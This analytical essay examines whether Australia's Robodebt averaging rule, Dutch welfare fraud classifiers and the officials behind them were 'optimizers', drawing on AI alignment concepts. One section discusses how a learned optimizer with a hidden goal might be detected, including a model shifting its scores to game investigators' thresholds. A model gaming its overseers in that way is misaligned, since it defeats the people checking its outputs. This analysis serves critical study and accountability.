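Person A earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims no benefit. A then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights on benefit with no income. A has been paid correctly and owes nothing. But if the employer's dates cover the whole year, the software divides A$26,000 by 26 and gets A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income, A's benefit should have been A$425 a fortnight lower, so the software calculates a debt of A$5,525 over the 13 fortnights.

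Correct dates would have prevented this, because they would have kept all of A's pay in the fortnights when A was working. The averaging rule did the most damage by moving a person's income from periods off benefit to periods on benefit.

Something similar happened to Deanna Amato, who brought the test case. She worked full-time for half of the financial year and then claimed a student payment, but Centrelink averaged her income over the whole year. It sent eight letters to an address she had left and then took her tax refund of A$1,709.87, according to Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her. Whiteford records that the original debt was just over A$3,200 before the penalty. After she went to court, Centrelink asked her employers what they had paid her and reduced the debt to A$1.48.

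Person B is on benefit all year, earns A$600 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, and reports all of it. The correct reduction is A$225 in each working fortnight, or A$2,925 in total. Averaging treats B as earning A$300 every fortnight, which gives a reduction of A$75 in all 26 fortnights, or A$1,950. Over the whole year, averaging makes it look as if the government underpaid B by A$975.

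This happens because averaging spreads B's income into fortnights in which B had not used the A$150 allowance. Under this income test, averaging cannot increase the total reduction for someone who is on benefit all year, unless they sometimes earn so much that their payment stops.

However, B's result changes if the software counts only the fortnights in which the average is higher than the reported income. In each of the 13 fortnights without work, the average is A$300 and B reported no income, which produces a false overpayment of A$75. The working fortnights, where the average is too low, no longer offset these overpayments, so B appears to owe A$975.

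The official descriptions suggest that Robodebt made this one-sided comparison. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the process determined how much the average "exceeded" the reported income for a fortnight. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* describes the department inferring an overpayment in any fortnight when the average went above a threshold. Neither mentions a credit for fortnights in which the average was too low. These short summaries could have left out a later adjustment, but a one-sided comparison is the more natural reading.

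Person B would rarely have received a letter, though, because the first step compared yearly totals. B's total would be A$7,800 in both sets of records unless something else made them differ, such as the employer appearing under two names. Person A's totals would be A$26,000 and zero, although A had no reason to report wages to Centrelink while claiming nothing. The comparison therefore tended to pick out the people for whom averaging worked worst.

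Person C is on benefit all year and has the same earnings as B, but reports none of them. C owes A$2,925. The software compares average earnings of A$300 with a reported income of zero in each of the 26 fortnights, so it charges C only A$1,950.

| | Truly owed | Averaging, both directions counted | Averaging, only excesses counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | A$0 | A$5,525 | A$5,525 |
| Person B | A$0 | A$975 owed to B | A$975 |
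| Person C | A$2,925 | A$1,950 | A$1,950 |

Glenn found cases where the debt was too high and cases where it was too low. He asked the department how many of each there were likely to be, and it replied that it had never modelled this.

### Hardly anyone had a steady income

Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. In 2023, Whiteford analysed government data for the Royal Commission to find out how many recipients did. He reported in Austaxpolicy that, among recipients with any income, fewer than 3 per cent of those on youth payments had a stable income over the financial year. The figure was about 5 per cent for Newstart, the main unemployment payment, and for the student payment Austudy, and between 5 and 10 per cent for parenting payments.

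More than 80 per cent of the people with unstable incomes had periods when their fortnightly earnings were over A$200 above or below their average. Under the simplified test, misstating income above the free allowance by A$200 changes a fortnight's benefit by A$100.

Many people had also received benefits for only part of a year, as Person A did. Governments had spent decades encouraging recipients to take irregular work. Whiteford counts more than 20 changes to social security law since 1980 meant to get people into part-time and casual jobs.

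These figures explain how such a crude rule could harm so many people without targeting anyone. An unstable income doesn't prove that a particular debt was false, though, since some people had failed to report their earnings.

### Testing the code

Robodebt's calculation fails the search test, because it had no options to compare. It divided the income in one way and produced one result.

Robodebt's software used the employer's dates even when other dates would have produced a bigger debt. It would have been a small, crude optimizer of debt if it had calculated each debt twice, once using the employer's dates and once using the whole year, and then sent the larger bill. This would have needed only a few more lines of code.

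The part of the process that came closest to search was older than Robodebt. The department gave each discrepancy a risk weighting for how likely it was to result in a debt, based on its size and how long the person had been on benefits. Officers then investigated the 20,000 highest-ranked cases out of 300,000. This is a simple kind of selection by an objective.

Robodebt made the ranking matter less and did less selecting than the old system, which used human officers. Staff handled the next 100,000 cases in the interim year, and from July 2016 the department released all the remaining ones into the online system, expecting about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17. Glenn thought the later cases might include more discrepancies that weren't debts, and the Royal Commission thought the 20,000 cases reviewed each year had probably already yielded most of the overpayments.

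However, averaging resembles the one-step program that one of Flint's readers wanted to count as an optimizer. The average is the single number with the smallest total squared distance from the 26 real fortnightly incomes. If single-step calculations count as optimization, then Robodebt's averaging step optimized closeness to the person's real income, assuming one number had to be used for every fortnight, so it would still be wrong to call it an optimizer of debts.

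A payslip is the obvious disturbance to use in the disturbance test. If the software was steering towards debts, it should have found another way to reach them when given this new evidence. But in five of the complaints that Glenn investigated, the debts fell from a total of A$16,211 to A$1,210 once the real earnings were taken into account, with two of the five falling to zero.

These five people had complained to the Ombudsman, so they are not a typical sample, and staff did some of the recalculating. But Glenn was also satisfied that the software itself would calculate a debt accurately if given complete information. Unlike a thermostat, which makes up for heat lost through an open window, Robodebt's software did nothing to make up for a lost debt. It did not, for example, bill the person for a different year or move on to somebody else sooner.

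The software also fails the adaptation test. If chasing averaged debts had started to cost more than it brought in, the software would have kept raising them, because nothing in the procedure fed the results of past debts back into the rule. It also treated everyone who did not reply the same way, whatever the reason. Henman cites the department's admission that more than 6,500 of the 217,403 notices issued up to March 2017 had gone to out-of-date addresses, and the software could not distinguish those people from people who had read the letter and ignored it.

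There was also little outside checking. According to IDM, Elea Wurth of Deloitte, who examined the data matching for the Royal Commission, reported that the scheme lacked proper governance, controls and risk management.

The department changed the system in early 2017 after public criticism. It put a telephone number on the letters, gave people 28 days from receiving them to respond, began accepting bank statements and sent more of the complicated cases to staff. If the people who made these changes count as part of the system, the system adapted at least a little. But, as with the thermostat's designers, the changes are evidence about the department, not the code.

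### Bias and pursuit

One can still reasonably argue that the rule was an optimizer by looking at the procedure as a whole. The comparison apparently counted errors in only one direction, people who did not respond were given a debt, and the burden of proof lay with the person least likely to have the records. Each of these features pushed results the same way, so it seems odd to describe them all as neutral arithmetic.

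Averaging was also hard to avoid. The system averaged a person's income if they never received the letter, received it and did nothing, or confirmed a correct yearly total, as Mr S did. It did the same if they entered figures outside its tolerances and couldn't support them with payslips. If they entered their pay for only some fortnights, the software averaged the remaining income over the remaining fortnights. Because all these routes led to averaging, the procedure looks a lot like an optimizing system in Flint's sense.

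Yudkowsky's measure of optimization also seems to support the argument. If errors were equally likely to favour either side, a long run of errors against recipients would score many bits of optimization, and Robodebt raised hundreds of thousands of debts.

But all those routes led to an averaged income, which did not always mean a debt. About 30 per cent of the interventions in the pilot produced no debt, and Person C's debt comes out too small. At most, the procedure resembles Flint's example of a ball rolling into a valley. It moves towards an averaged income unless a full set of payslips stops it, as a fence would stop the ball. If the ball counts as an optimizer, the procedure can be called a weak one, but that label is not a reason for alarm.

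The run of errors in one direction is also weaker evidence of a goal than it seems. The supposed goal fails Yudkowsky's own test because the averaging rule predicts the results better. The rule can be used to predict A's false debt to the dollar, while the goal of raising debts doesn't predict the amount and gives the wrong result for Person C. A system maximizing debt would have asked C's employer for the payroll records, which the department had the legal power to do, and collected another A$975. Instead, the department stopped using that power and accepted the lower figure.

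A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy is biased, but it is not trying to make people heavier. Removing the cause of an error helps show whether a system is biased or pursuing a goal. If someone resets the scale, the extra two kilograms disappear and do not come back another way. If a programmer had made Robodebt count errors in both directions, Person B's debt of A$975 would have become a credit of A$975, and the rest of the code would have run as before. A system pursuing debts would have tried to replace the lost money, perhaps by shortening the deadline for replies or lowering the threshold for sending letters, but only a person could change Robodebt's deadline and threshold.

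A consistent bias in a rule may still be evidence that someone was using the rule to pursue that result, just as customers have good reason to suspect a butcher whose scale always reads heavy. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, raised a similar suspicion with Ryman. On what she called the "cynical view", the department had gone ahead because the pilot showed that more than half of people wouldn't respond, so it could then raise the debts. Ryman replied that he didn't think this was the outcome they were looking for, and that they had wanted people to engage.

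## Do fraud classifiers trained to flag cases optimize anything?

It is more reasonable to call a fraud classifier an "optimizer" than Robodebt's averaging rule, because an optimizing process at least helped to make the classifier. It is less clear whether anything continues to optimize after that. Optimization might happen at three points: when developers fit the model, when officials use it to choose whom to investigate, and when developers refit it to what the investigators found.

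The best-documented case is Rotterdam's. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative journalism organization, sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across a dozen countries, and Rotterdam was the only city to hand over its model. The city refused to release the training data but sent charts whose source code turned out to contain it. Rotterdam had built the model with help from the consulting firm Accenture. From 2017 to 2021, it used the model's scores to choose whom to investigate among roughly 30,000 people on welfare.

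### Fitting the model

Training starts with a table of past cases. In Rotterdam, each row was a person the city had already investigated, with 315 facts about them and a label for whether investigators had found fraud. The facts included age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on the person's appearance. Lighthouse Reports found that the fraud label also covered people who had broken a rule by accident.

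If the label is 1 for fraud and 0 for no fraud, and the model gives everyone a score between 0 and 1, one simple version of the training procedure's objective is to minimize

average error = (1 ÷ n) × sum of (score − label)²

over the n past cases. A score of 0.8 adds 0.04 to the sum if the person had broken the rules and 0.64 if they hadn't. Developers often measure error in other ways, but the principle is the same.

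Rotterdam used a gradient boosting machine, which combined 500 decision trees. Each tree is a series of at most nine questions about a person, and the answers lead to a number that raises or lowers the person's score. The training procedure adds one tree at a time to correct the mistakes that remain. If splitting people by age would cut the average error from 0.25 to 0.22, and splitting them by number of addresses would cut it only to 0.24, the procedure splits them by age.

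This fitting procedure passes all three tests for an optimizer. It compares options by an objective. It also recovers from disturbances. If somebody damaged the fiftieth tree during training, the procedure would fit the later trees to reduce the added error, much as Flint's square-root program recovers when somebody overwrites its guess. Finally, it adapts. If somebody reversed all the labels, the procedure would choose different adjustments, because the original ones would now increase the error.

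But the objective is calculated only from the table. It has no term for debts, savings or the effect of an investigation on the person investigated, so the procedure can't favour a model for the extra money it would bring in.

The fitting stops once training ends. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, describe training and use as separate phases of machine learning. When Rotterdam's model was in use, it was a fixed calculation. The computer ran 315 facts about a person through the 500 trees, added up their outputs and scaled the total to between 0 and 1. This calculation is much longer than dividing by 26, but it doesn't steer toward an outcome any more than that division does. If a clerk entered the wrong date of birth and the score fell, nothing in the model would raise it again.

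### Choosing whom to investigate

A fraud score affects recipients only when somebody acts on it. Rotterdam ranked its recipients by score and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people in an average year. Some only had to send in documents such as bank statements, while others had home visits during which investigators reportedly searched the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

Investigating the highest-ranked people is a simple kind of selection by an objective, like the ranking that Australian officers worked from before Robodebt. If the number of places is fixed, the system can also make up for one kind of disturbance. When someone in the top 1,000 moves away, the person ranked 1,001st takes their place, and the number of investigations stays the same. Robodebt's software did not select a replacement when a debt fell through.

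What the ranking optimizes depends on what the score measures. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that Person D was overpaid by A$500, and a 10 per cent chance that Person E was overpaid by A$5,000. Person F was certainly not overpaid, but there is a 40 per cent chance that they were underpaid by A$2,000.

| | Chance of overpayment | Expected overpayment | Expected error in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
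| Person D | 30% | A$150 | A$150 |
| Person E | 10% | A$500 | A$500 |
| Person F | 0% | A$0 | A$800 |

Using the same predictions, a department with time for one investigation would choose D if it ranked cases by likelihood, E if it ranked them by money, and F if it wanted to correct the largest errors. A model trained on yes-or-no labels ranks by likelihood unless somebody multiplies its scores by an amount of money, so developers can determine the objective just by using the labels they already have.

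*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "target-construct mismatch" for a gap between what developers want and what they train a model to predict. The police, for example, might want to maximize speeding tickets when the public wants safer roads. Rotterdam had such a mismatch. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it wanted to find changes in people's circumstances quickly, so that nobody would receive too much or too little for long. F is an important case by that standard, but the labels recorded only whether people had broken the rules, so even a model that fit them perfectly would not have put F on the list.

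### What Rotterdam's scores were worth

According to the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50 per cent better at finding fraud than random selection. Rotterdam's random investigations found some violation in about 21 per cent of cases. If the 50 per cent refers to the success rate of investigations, the model raised that rate to about 32 per cent, and roughly two in three people it flagged had done nothing wrong. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, who reviewed the performance data for Lighthouse Reports, called the model "essentially random guessing".

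To test for bias, the journalists made two copies of the training data. They changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, left everything else unchanged, and scored both. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the highest-scoring tenth. When the journalists changed everyone's language skills, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch to be in that tenth. The differences added up when the journalists changed several facts at once, and a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged.

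These experiments show what raised the scores, but not whether the scores were wrong. The journalists never got the labels, so they couldn't check whether the groups with higher scores had broken the rules more often.

Age influenced the score more than anything else, with younger people scoring higher, but there is good reason to distrust this effect. The training data contained only 52 people under 27, or 0.4 per cent of the cases, whereas nearly 7 per cent of the city's welfare recipients were under 27. The procedure minimized the error on the training cases, and with so few young people among them, it could easily have fitted a coincidence.

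Rotterdam could have discovered much of this itself. Its code included a script to check whether the model flagged too many people of a particular age, gender, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed that it had not used it. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that officials could have identified the biases before introducing the system by looking critically at its categories.

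### Retraining on the results

Rotterdam fitted a new model every year, using the results of earlier investigations. This makes the process look more like an optimizer, because each model's scores affected whom the city investigated, and the results of those investigations affected the next model.

The city risks learning only about the people it checks. The useful estimate is P(fraud | facts), the chance that a person with certain characteristics has broken the rules. But the training data can provide only P(fraud | facts, investigated), the chance among similar people whom somebody had a reason to investigate.

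Lighthouse Reports explains how investigation results in Rotterdam could differ from actual rates of rule-breaking. Some cases came from anonymous tips, and others came from campaigns that targeted a particular group, such as young men in one neighbourhood. Suppose that 20 per cent of both men and women have broken a rule, that tips are right half the time, and that campaigns find violations in 20 per cent of cases. The city investigates 100 women, 80 of them because of tips, and finds 40 + 4 = 44 violations. It investigates 100 men, only 20 of them because of tips, and finds 10 + 16 = 26. A model that fits these results well will give women higher scores, even though women are no more likely than men to break the rules.

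Retraining corrects some of this, mainly scores that are too high. If the model starts flagging women whom nobody has reported, investigators will find violations in only about 20 per cent of those cases, and retraining on the results will lower women's scores. But if a group's scores are too low, investigators will check few of its members and gather little evidence to correct the mistake.

Lighthouse Reports warns of a worse problem, a loop in which extra attention to a group strengthens the bias against it. This would happen if developers treated everyone who hadn't been investigated as honest. Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, 20 per cent of each group have broken a rule, and the city investigates 150 people in one group and 50 in the other. It finds 30 violations in the first group and 10 in the second, so the first appears three times as dishonest and attracts even more investigations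 the next year. Rotterdam avoided this mistake because it trained only on people it had investigated. A weaker loop is still possible if investigators find more violations when they look harder, which seems likely when the label includes accidental mistakes.

Rotterdam also investigated some people at random. A random sample is the best protection against both problems because it includes people with low scores, but the city mixed the results in with all the others.

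Annual retraining passes the adaptation test in a limited way, because the results of past flags change future ones. But the process doesn't plan, because each year's fitting minimizes error on that year's data and no step chooses whom to flag in order to influence the next year's data. Rotterdam's system had no way to investigate people whose predictions were uncertain in order to learn more, or to keep returning to groups that were easy to predict so that its error stayed low, as a system that optimized over several years might.

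People made the larger changes. Rotterdam changed its selection of variables four times and put the model on hold in 2021. According to a WIRED article republished by the Pulitzer Center, the pause followed an audit that found citizens couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data risked producing biased results. In 2023 the city said it was working on a replacement, and Van Schie and her co-authors date the end of the old system to that year.

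### Could a classifier contain an optimizer of its own?

The arguments about catastrophic risk would apply much more directly to a fraud classifier if it were a learned optimizer, searching for ways to meet an objective of its own.

Rotterdam's model was almost certainly not an optimizer. It consisted of 500 decision trees, each containing at most nine questions about the person being scored. It didn't generate and compare possible scores, and it had no representation of the city's budget or of what investigators did with its output. By Hubinger and colleagues' reasoning, training was also unlikely to produce search, because the task involved processing the same 315 types of fact in the same way every time.

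One kind of evidence for a learned optimizer would come from inside the model. Researchers would need to find a part that generates alternatives, and another that evaluates them against some standard and influences which one the model selects. Anyone patient enough can look for these parts in a decision tree, but the search is far harder in a large neural network.

Changing how investigators respond to scores could also provide evidence. Suppose they began to ignore every score above 0.9. A model that optimized for getting people investigated, and had data on this change, would start giving 0.89 to the people it had scored highest. Rotterdam's model would have kept giving them 0.95, because none of its inputs described what investigators did.

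A third sign would be a model that skilfully pursued the wrong thing in new conditions, like the maze-solver that learned to find red objects rather than doors. Fraud classifiers often go wrong in new conditions, but usually they just become less accurate, as happened in Amsterdam.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019, aiming to avoid the earlier Dutch scandals. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city consulted experts, tested for bias and dropped some variables after objections from a council that included welfare recipients. The council still opposed the project. The city hoped to investigate fewer applicants while finding more real errors, and forecast that this would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

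Developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and whether they had received benefits before, and left out gender, nationality and age. The model was an explainable boosting machine, a type that makes it relatively easy to see how each fact affects the score. The label was whether an application had been "investigation worthy", and the city admitted to Lighthouse Reports that its staff had interpreted this subjectively.

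Smart Check sent every application that scored above 0.56 to an investigator. Because it used a threshold instead of ranking applicants, it could flag any number of them.

The first version was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, although nationality wasn't among its inputs. The developers had known that other facts could stand in for nationality. The city also tested its caseworkers and found that they instead wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often.

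Even the claim that the model was harder on foreigners depends on how one counts. These are the figures for the first version:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first two measures, but harder on Dutch applicants by the third, since a flag against a Dutch person was more likely to be wrong. If the groups' true rates of error differ, making one measure equal generally makes another less equal. The city decided to equalize the first measure, so that each group would bear a similar share of needless investigations.

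To do this, developers gave each past case a weight, which changes the objective to

weighted error = (1 ÷ n) × sum of weight × (score − label)²

The developers weighted the cases so that mistakes about some counted for more than mistakes about others. They gave more weight to Western applicants who had needed investigating and to non-Western applicants who hadn't, and less weight to the rest. When they fitted the model again, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants nearly vanished, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew.

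The fitting procedure was minimizing error on the cases, with whatever weights people gave it, and two changes to the system help to show this. Leaving out nationality did not prevent the bias, because the procedure could use other facts to match the labels. That result alone could suggest a system finding another way to flag foreigners. But changing the weights did remove the bias, at least in testing, which would not have happened so easily if the procedure's objective had been to flag foreigners.

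In 2023 the city tried the new version on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than foreigners. It also led to more investigations than before and was hardly any better than caseworkers at choosing them.

A hidden goal of flagging foreigners would not explain the bias that appeared after people had removed the original one, because the new bias ran in the opposite direction. The increase in investigations can be explained by the training data, in which more than half of the cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while the city's normal process flagged only around 7 per cent of people. A model fitted to such data will tend to give scores that are too high in normal use, so too many will pass a threshold of 0.56. Lighthouse Reports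 thinks the city could have solved this by raising the threshold, but found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

In November 2023, the city official responsible for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, announced that he was stopping the pilot. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Some of the people who had worked on it wanted to keep testing for another year. The software could not influence the decision, so all the pressure to continue came from staff. Amsterdam went back to using caseworkers, although its tests had found that they were also biased.

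### The childcare model and "presumably optimised"

There is much less public evidence about the Dutch childcare-benefit model. The scandal was far larger than anything in Rotterdam or Amsterdam, with nearly 35,000 parents wrongly accused of fraud, but the model's contribution is uncertain. In a summary of their paper, Wang and colleagues describe the model as an algorithm that wrongly accused 30,000 parents. Lighthouse Reports more carefully describes it as a machine-learning model that was one of several methods of choosing parents to investigate, and says the extent of its role remains unclear. The Dutch Data Protection Authority criticized the model for using income and whether a person was a Dutch national.

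Chin and colleagues cite sources for the scandal as a whole but none for their statement that the model "presumably optimised" for flagging features of nationality and income. The statement could mean three different things.

The claim that such a classifier optimized for nationality could mean that training rewarded it for flagging people of certain nationalities. That would be true if the labels marked nationality, but there is no evidence that they did. With ordinary labels for fraud or error, training gives weight to nationality only as far as it helps the model match those labels. If investigators had treated foreigners more harshly, or had investigated foreigners mostly when they already had strong suspicions, nationality would have helped a great deal. Training would then have optimized agreement with past investigations and used nationality to achieve it. The model might flag the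 same people as one rewarded for flagging by nationality, but the remedy would be different, because changing the labels or the weights would change who was flagged.

The claim could also be about the finished model, which would then have had to steer towards flagging such people. Nothing known about the model supports this, since fixed weights would produce the same pattern of accusations without any steering. This reading also fits badly with Chin and colleagues' framework, which separates entities that set goals from the systems they use to achieve them. They class traditional AI with little autonomy as a system and suggest that only more autonomous AI agents might be entities.

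The remaining possibility is that officials wanted to investigate foreigners and people on low incomes, and chose inputs or cases accordingly. This may well be the most important question about the scandal, but answering it requires evidence about what officials did, not about the model's mathematics. The evidence doesn't support describing the model as "presumably optimised", and saying that it used nationality and income to decide whom to flag would be enough to condemn it.

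### Systems still hidden or still in use

Even less is known about SyRI, a system that several Dutch government bodies used to combine their records and look for fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) reports that the government kept secret the risk model, the algorithm that compared people's records with it, and the method officials used to examine the results. The government refused to disclose them to parliament, arguing that fraudsters could use the information. It also withheld them from the court that ruled in 2020 that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to privacy.

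The government gave a few examples of SyRI's risk indicators. One was that a person had several garages and had owned several vehicles, which the government took as a sign that they were probably hiding assets. This sounds like a rule an official wrote, though it could have come from data. So we can't tell whether SyRI was a trained model, let alone whether it optimized anything. People who cite it as a case of misaligned AI are guessing both that it was AI and that it was misaligned.

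France's national family-benefits authority, CNAF, also scores recipients, and it told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. By June 2025, campaigners were taking CNAF to court, claiming that the model discriminates against people with low incomes or disabilities. Their claim could be true even if the score has no goal, since Rotterdam's model had none and still produced large differences between groups.

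*Challenging a 'Hurt First, Fix Later' Algorithmic System* (Qian, 2026) reports that the British government is still expanding its use of such tools. They mainly use data matching and risk scoring, and officials rarely disclose in detail how they work. Qian reports that the Department for Work and Pensions wrongly flagged more than 200,000 people for possible fraud or error. Britain's data protection regulator found no evidence that the algorithms had caused people undue harm, but critics are not satisfied. A wrong flag may lead to anything from a quick check to months without money, so the number of flags alone is a poor measure of the damage.

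### What "predictive optimization" means

Wang and colleagues make the best case that these classifiers involve optimization. They use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. They found 47 possible examples in a review of 387 articles, reports and web pages, and examined eight closely, including tools for setting bail and for investigating child abuse.

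Predictive optimization is so named because developers have "explicitly optimized" the rule to predict one outcome as accurately as possible. When people write a rule, they can argue about several aims at once, such as need, fairness and cost. With predictive optimization, developers choose an outcome and a training procedure produces the rule. Selecting the outcome and the data still involves political choices, even though the rule looks objective.

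This definition excludes software that applies rules written by people. Wang and colleagues give Indiana's automated welfare eligibility system as an example, and Robodebt would be excluded for the same reason. The Dutch city models are borderline. Rotterdam's estimated whether somebody had already broken a rule, rather than a future event, and Amsterdam's was meant to reproduce a caseworker's first check. Wang and colleagues would call copying human decisions "automating judgment", but they accept that the boundaries blur, and their points about poor labels and unrepresentative data apply to both models.

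In their phrase, "optimization" describes how the rule was made. The classifier, like the bottle cap, is a product of optimization, but that doesn't make it an optimizer. Their central criticism depends on this difference. They point out that training on past data does not directly optimize the effects of the decisions that follow. For example, a court might set higher bail for people who seem likely to reoffend, and the higher bail might make them more likely to do it. A system optimizing for less crime would have to take this into account, but a classifier only predicts. If developers retrain it on the new cases, the extra crime may even make its predictions look better.

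Something similar could happen in welfare. An investigation might delay someone's payments, so that they fall behind on rent, move in with a friend and forget to report the new address. The investigators then record a violation, and the flag goes into next year's training data as a success. This could happen even if no part of the system was designed to produce that outcome, and fitting the model more closely to the data would not prevent it.

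## Was the Australian department pursuing savings through the rule?

The officials behind Robodebt, who worked in two departments, could notice when something blocked their plan and look for a way around it, unlike the averaging rule or Rotterdam's classifier. The Department of Human Services ran Centrelink and designed the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and law. If either department was using Robodebt to pursue savings, it was mainly Human Services. The best evidence is what its officials did after Social Services told them the plan would need a change in the law.

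### What the government expected to save

The government that took office in September 2013 had listed budget control and debt reduction second among its election priorities. In January 2015 Scott Morrison, the new Minister for Social Services, said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Officials conceived the scheme in this climate, according to the Royal Commission's overview (quoted by the law blog barnoldlaw in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, also wrote of how far public servants would go to "oblige ministers on a quest for savings" (quoted in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report*, 2024).

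However, officials were estimating the savings before Morrison had the job. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, Mark Withnell, the Human Services manager in charge of payment integrity, wrote in November 2014 that the measure would probably save close to A$1 billion over four years. In his draft brief for Morrison in January, he raised the estimate to A$1.2 billion, based on 866,857 reviews, and said the savings would more than cover the cost of every other proposal in the brief.

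That works out to about A$1,384 per review, so the department had to do a very large number of reviews cheaply. Staff could do fewer than 30,000 a year by hand. At that rate, the reviews would have taken about 29 years.

People quote several larger figures for Robodebt's expected savings, mostly because the figures cover different things. The Australian Government's *Part 2*, from the May 2015 budget papers, gives savings of A$1.7 billion over five years for a package of welfare compliance measures, including a crackdown on fraud. Most of these savings were to come from Robodebt. The package was the second-largest item in the list of major savings in the Australian Government's *Appendix E* (2015).

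Another Australian Government document and Arthur, writing for the Parliamentary Library, both put the package's net savings at around A$1.5 billion over four years. If those four years begin in July 2015, the shorter period doesn't explain the difference from the A$1.7 billion total, because the package saved nothing before then. The departments' costs don't explain it either, because the yearly figures behind the A$1.7 billion already subtract them. The two totals must have been calculated differently.

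The government then extended the scheme to more years of income. Information Age's *govt turns to data matching to find 2bn* reports that the 2015 mid-year budget update forecast A$1.3 billion from this extension and A$700 million from a second data-matching measure. During the 2016 election campaign, Morrison, by then Treasurer, promised another A$1.1 billion. Pro Bono Australia's *Welfare Crackdown to Improve Coalition’s Budget Bottom Line* (2016) reports that this money would come largely from a welfare crackdown and unspent community and transport funds.

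*Robodebt*, by the policy scholar Moynihan, gives the biggest figure, A$4.77 billion, as the goal for the whole scheme but doesn't break it down. It is probably a running total of the 2015 and 2016 announcements, which add up to about A$4.8 billion.

| Date | What the forecast covers | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Robodebt's first three years of income data, before costs | A$1.2 billion |
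| March 2015 | The same, as presented to Cabinet | A$1.1 billion |
| May 2015 | The whole compliance package, after costs | A$1.5 billion or A$1.7 billion |
| Late 2015 | The extension and a second measure | About A$2 billion |
| June 2016 | Election promises, mostly on welfare | A$1.1 billion |
| Whole scheme | Probably the total of the announcements | A$4.77 billion |

### Targets inside the department

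A forecast in a budget paper is evidence of what ministers hoped for. It is also evidence about the department if it changed how people there worked. Karen Harfield, who became general manager for customer compliance at Human Services after the scheme had begun, told the Royal Commission that it did. In The New Daily's *Top staff ‘resistant’ to Robodebt overhaul*, she recalls realizing by about September 2016 that the system was averaging more people's incomes than planned. She testified that senior staff resisted an overhaul because the budget targets required a high number of reviews.

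When Harfield suggested a "major response", Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary above her, reacted angrily. Harfield said she could not move Golightly from the direction to "deliver the numbers". Golightly died before the inquiry, so she could not give her own account. But Moynihan also found that senior officials treated the desired savings as targets in practice, and that the department judged the scheme by its gross savings, with less regard for accuracy.

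The evidence about junior staff is more disputed. YourLifeChoices' *Robo-debt whistleblowers lift the lid on the controversial scheme* reports that six former compliance officers on outside contracts said they had quotas. One described a minimum of 15 debts a week, and another three "finalisations" a day. A photograph of an office whiteboard showed staff names beside the number of cases they had closed and the time taken.

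The department's spokesman, Hank Jongen, denied that staff had to finish a set number of reviews and said the numbers on the whiteboard were not debt targets. The former officers replied that team leaders set quotas, whatever the official policy was. A quota for finalized reviews rewards speed but doesn't directly reward finding debts, because an officer can finalize a review by finding that the person owes nothing. Such a quota could still have led to false debts, since waiting for someone's old payslips takes longer than accepting an average.

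Private debt collectors had a simpler incentive. One of them, Probe Group, told a Senate inquiry that it received a percentage of whatever it recovered for Centrelink, with no base payment, the Canberra Times reports. The tax office paid the same company a flat rate. Commission gives a collector no reason to care whether a debt is real, but Probe's chief operating officer said that banks and energy companies commonly pay this way. The collectors became involved only after the department had raised a debt, so their commissions do little to explain why it raised so many.

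### Why obstacles are better evidence than outcomes

Hundreds of thousands of false debts are weak evidence that anyone was pursuing savings, because carelessness could have produced them too. How officials responded to objections is more revealing. When officials learn that a plan may be unlawful, they have little reason to hide the problem if they were merely careless, but if they need the plan's results, they have a reason to look for another way to get them.

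Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose a careless department would have an 80 per cent chance of raising many false debts, and one pursuing savings a 90 per cent chance. The false debts then favour the savings explanation by only 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1 to 1. Now suppose that, after a legal warning, a careless department would have a 10 per cent chance of concealing the unlawful method and continuing to use it, and one pursuing savings a 60 per cent chance. Such conduct would favour the savings explanation by 6 to 1.

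The calculation compares only two explanations, and others may predict concealment equally well. For example, officials also hide things to protect their careers. What they changed and what they kept the same can help separate these motives.

### The legal advice and the Cabinet proposal

On 7 November 2014 a policy official at Social Services advised that averaging was inconsistent with the law, which required earnings to be assessed fortnight by fortnight. The official couldn't see how Human Services could defend debts based on averaging in court, especially when it had the power to get the real figures from employers. In December an in-house lawyer advised, in a single sentence, that debts calculated this way "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework".

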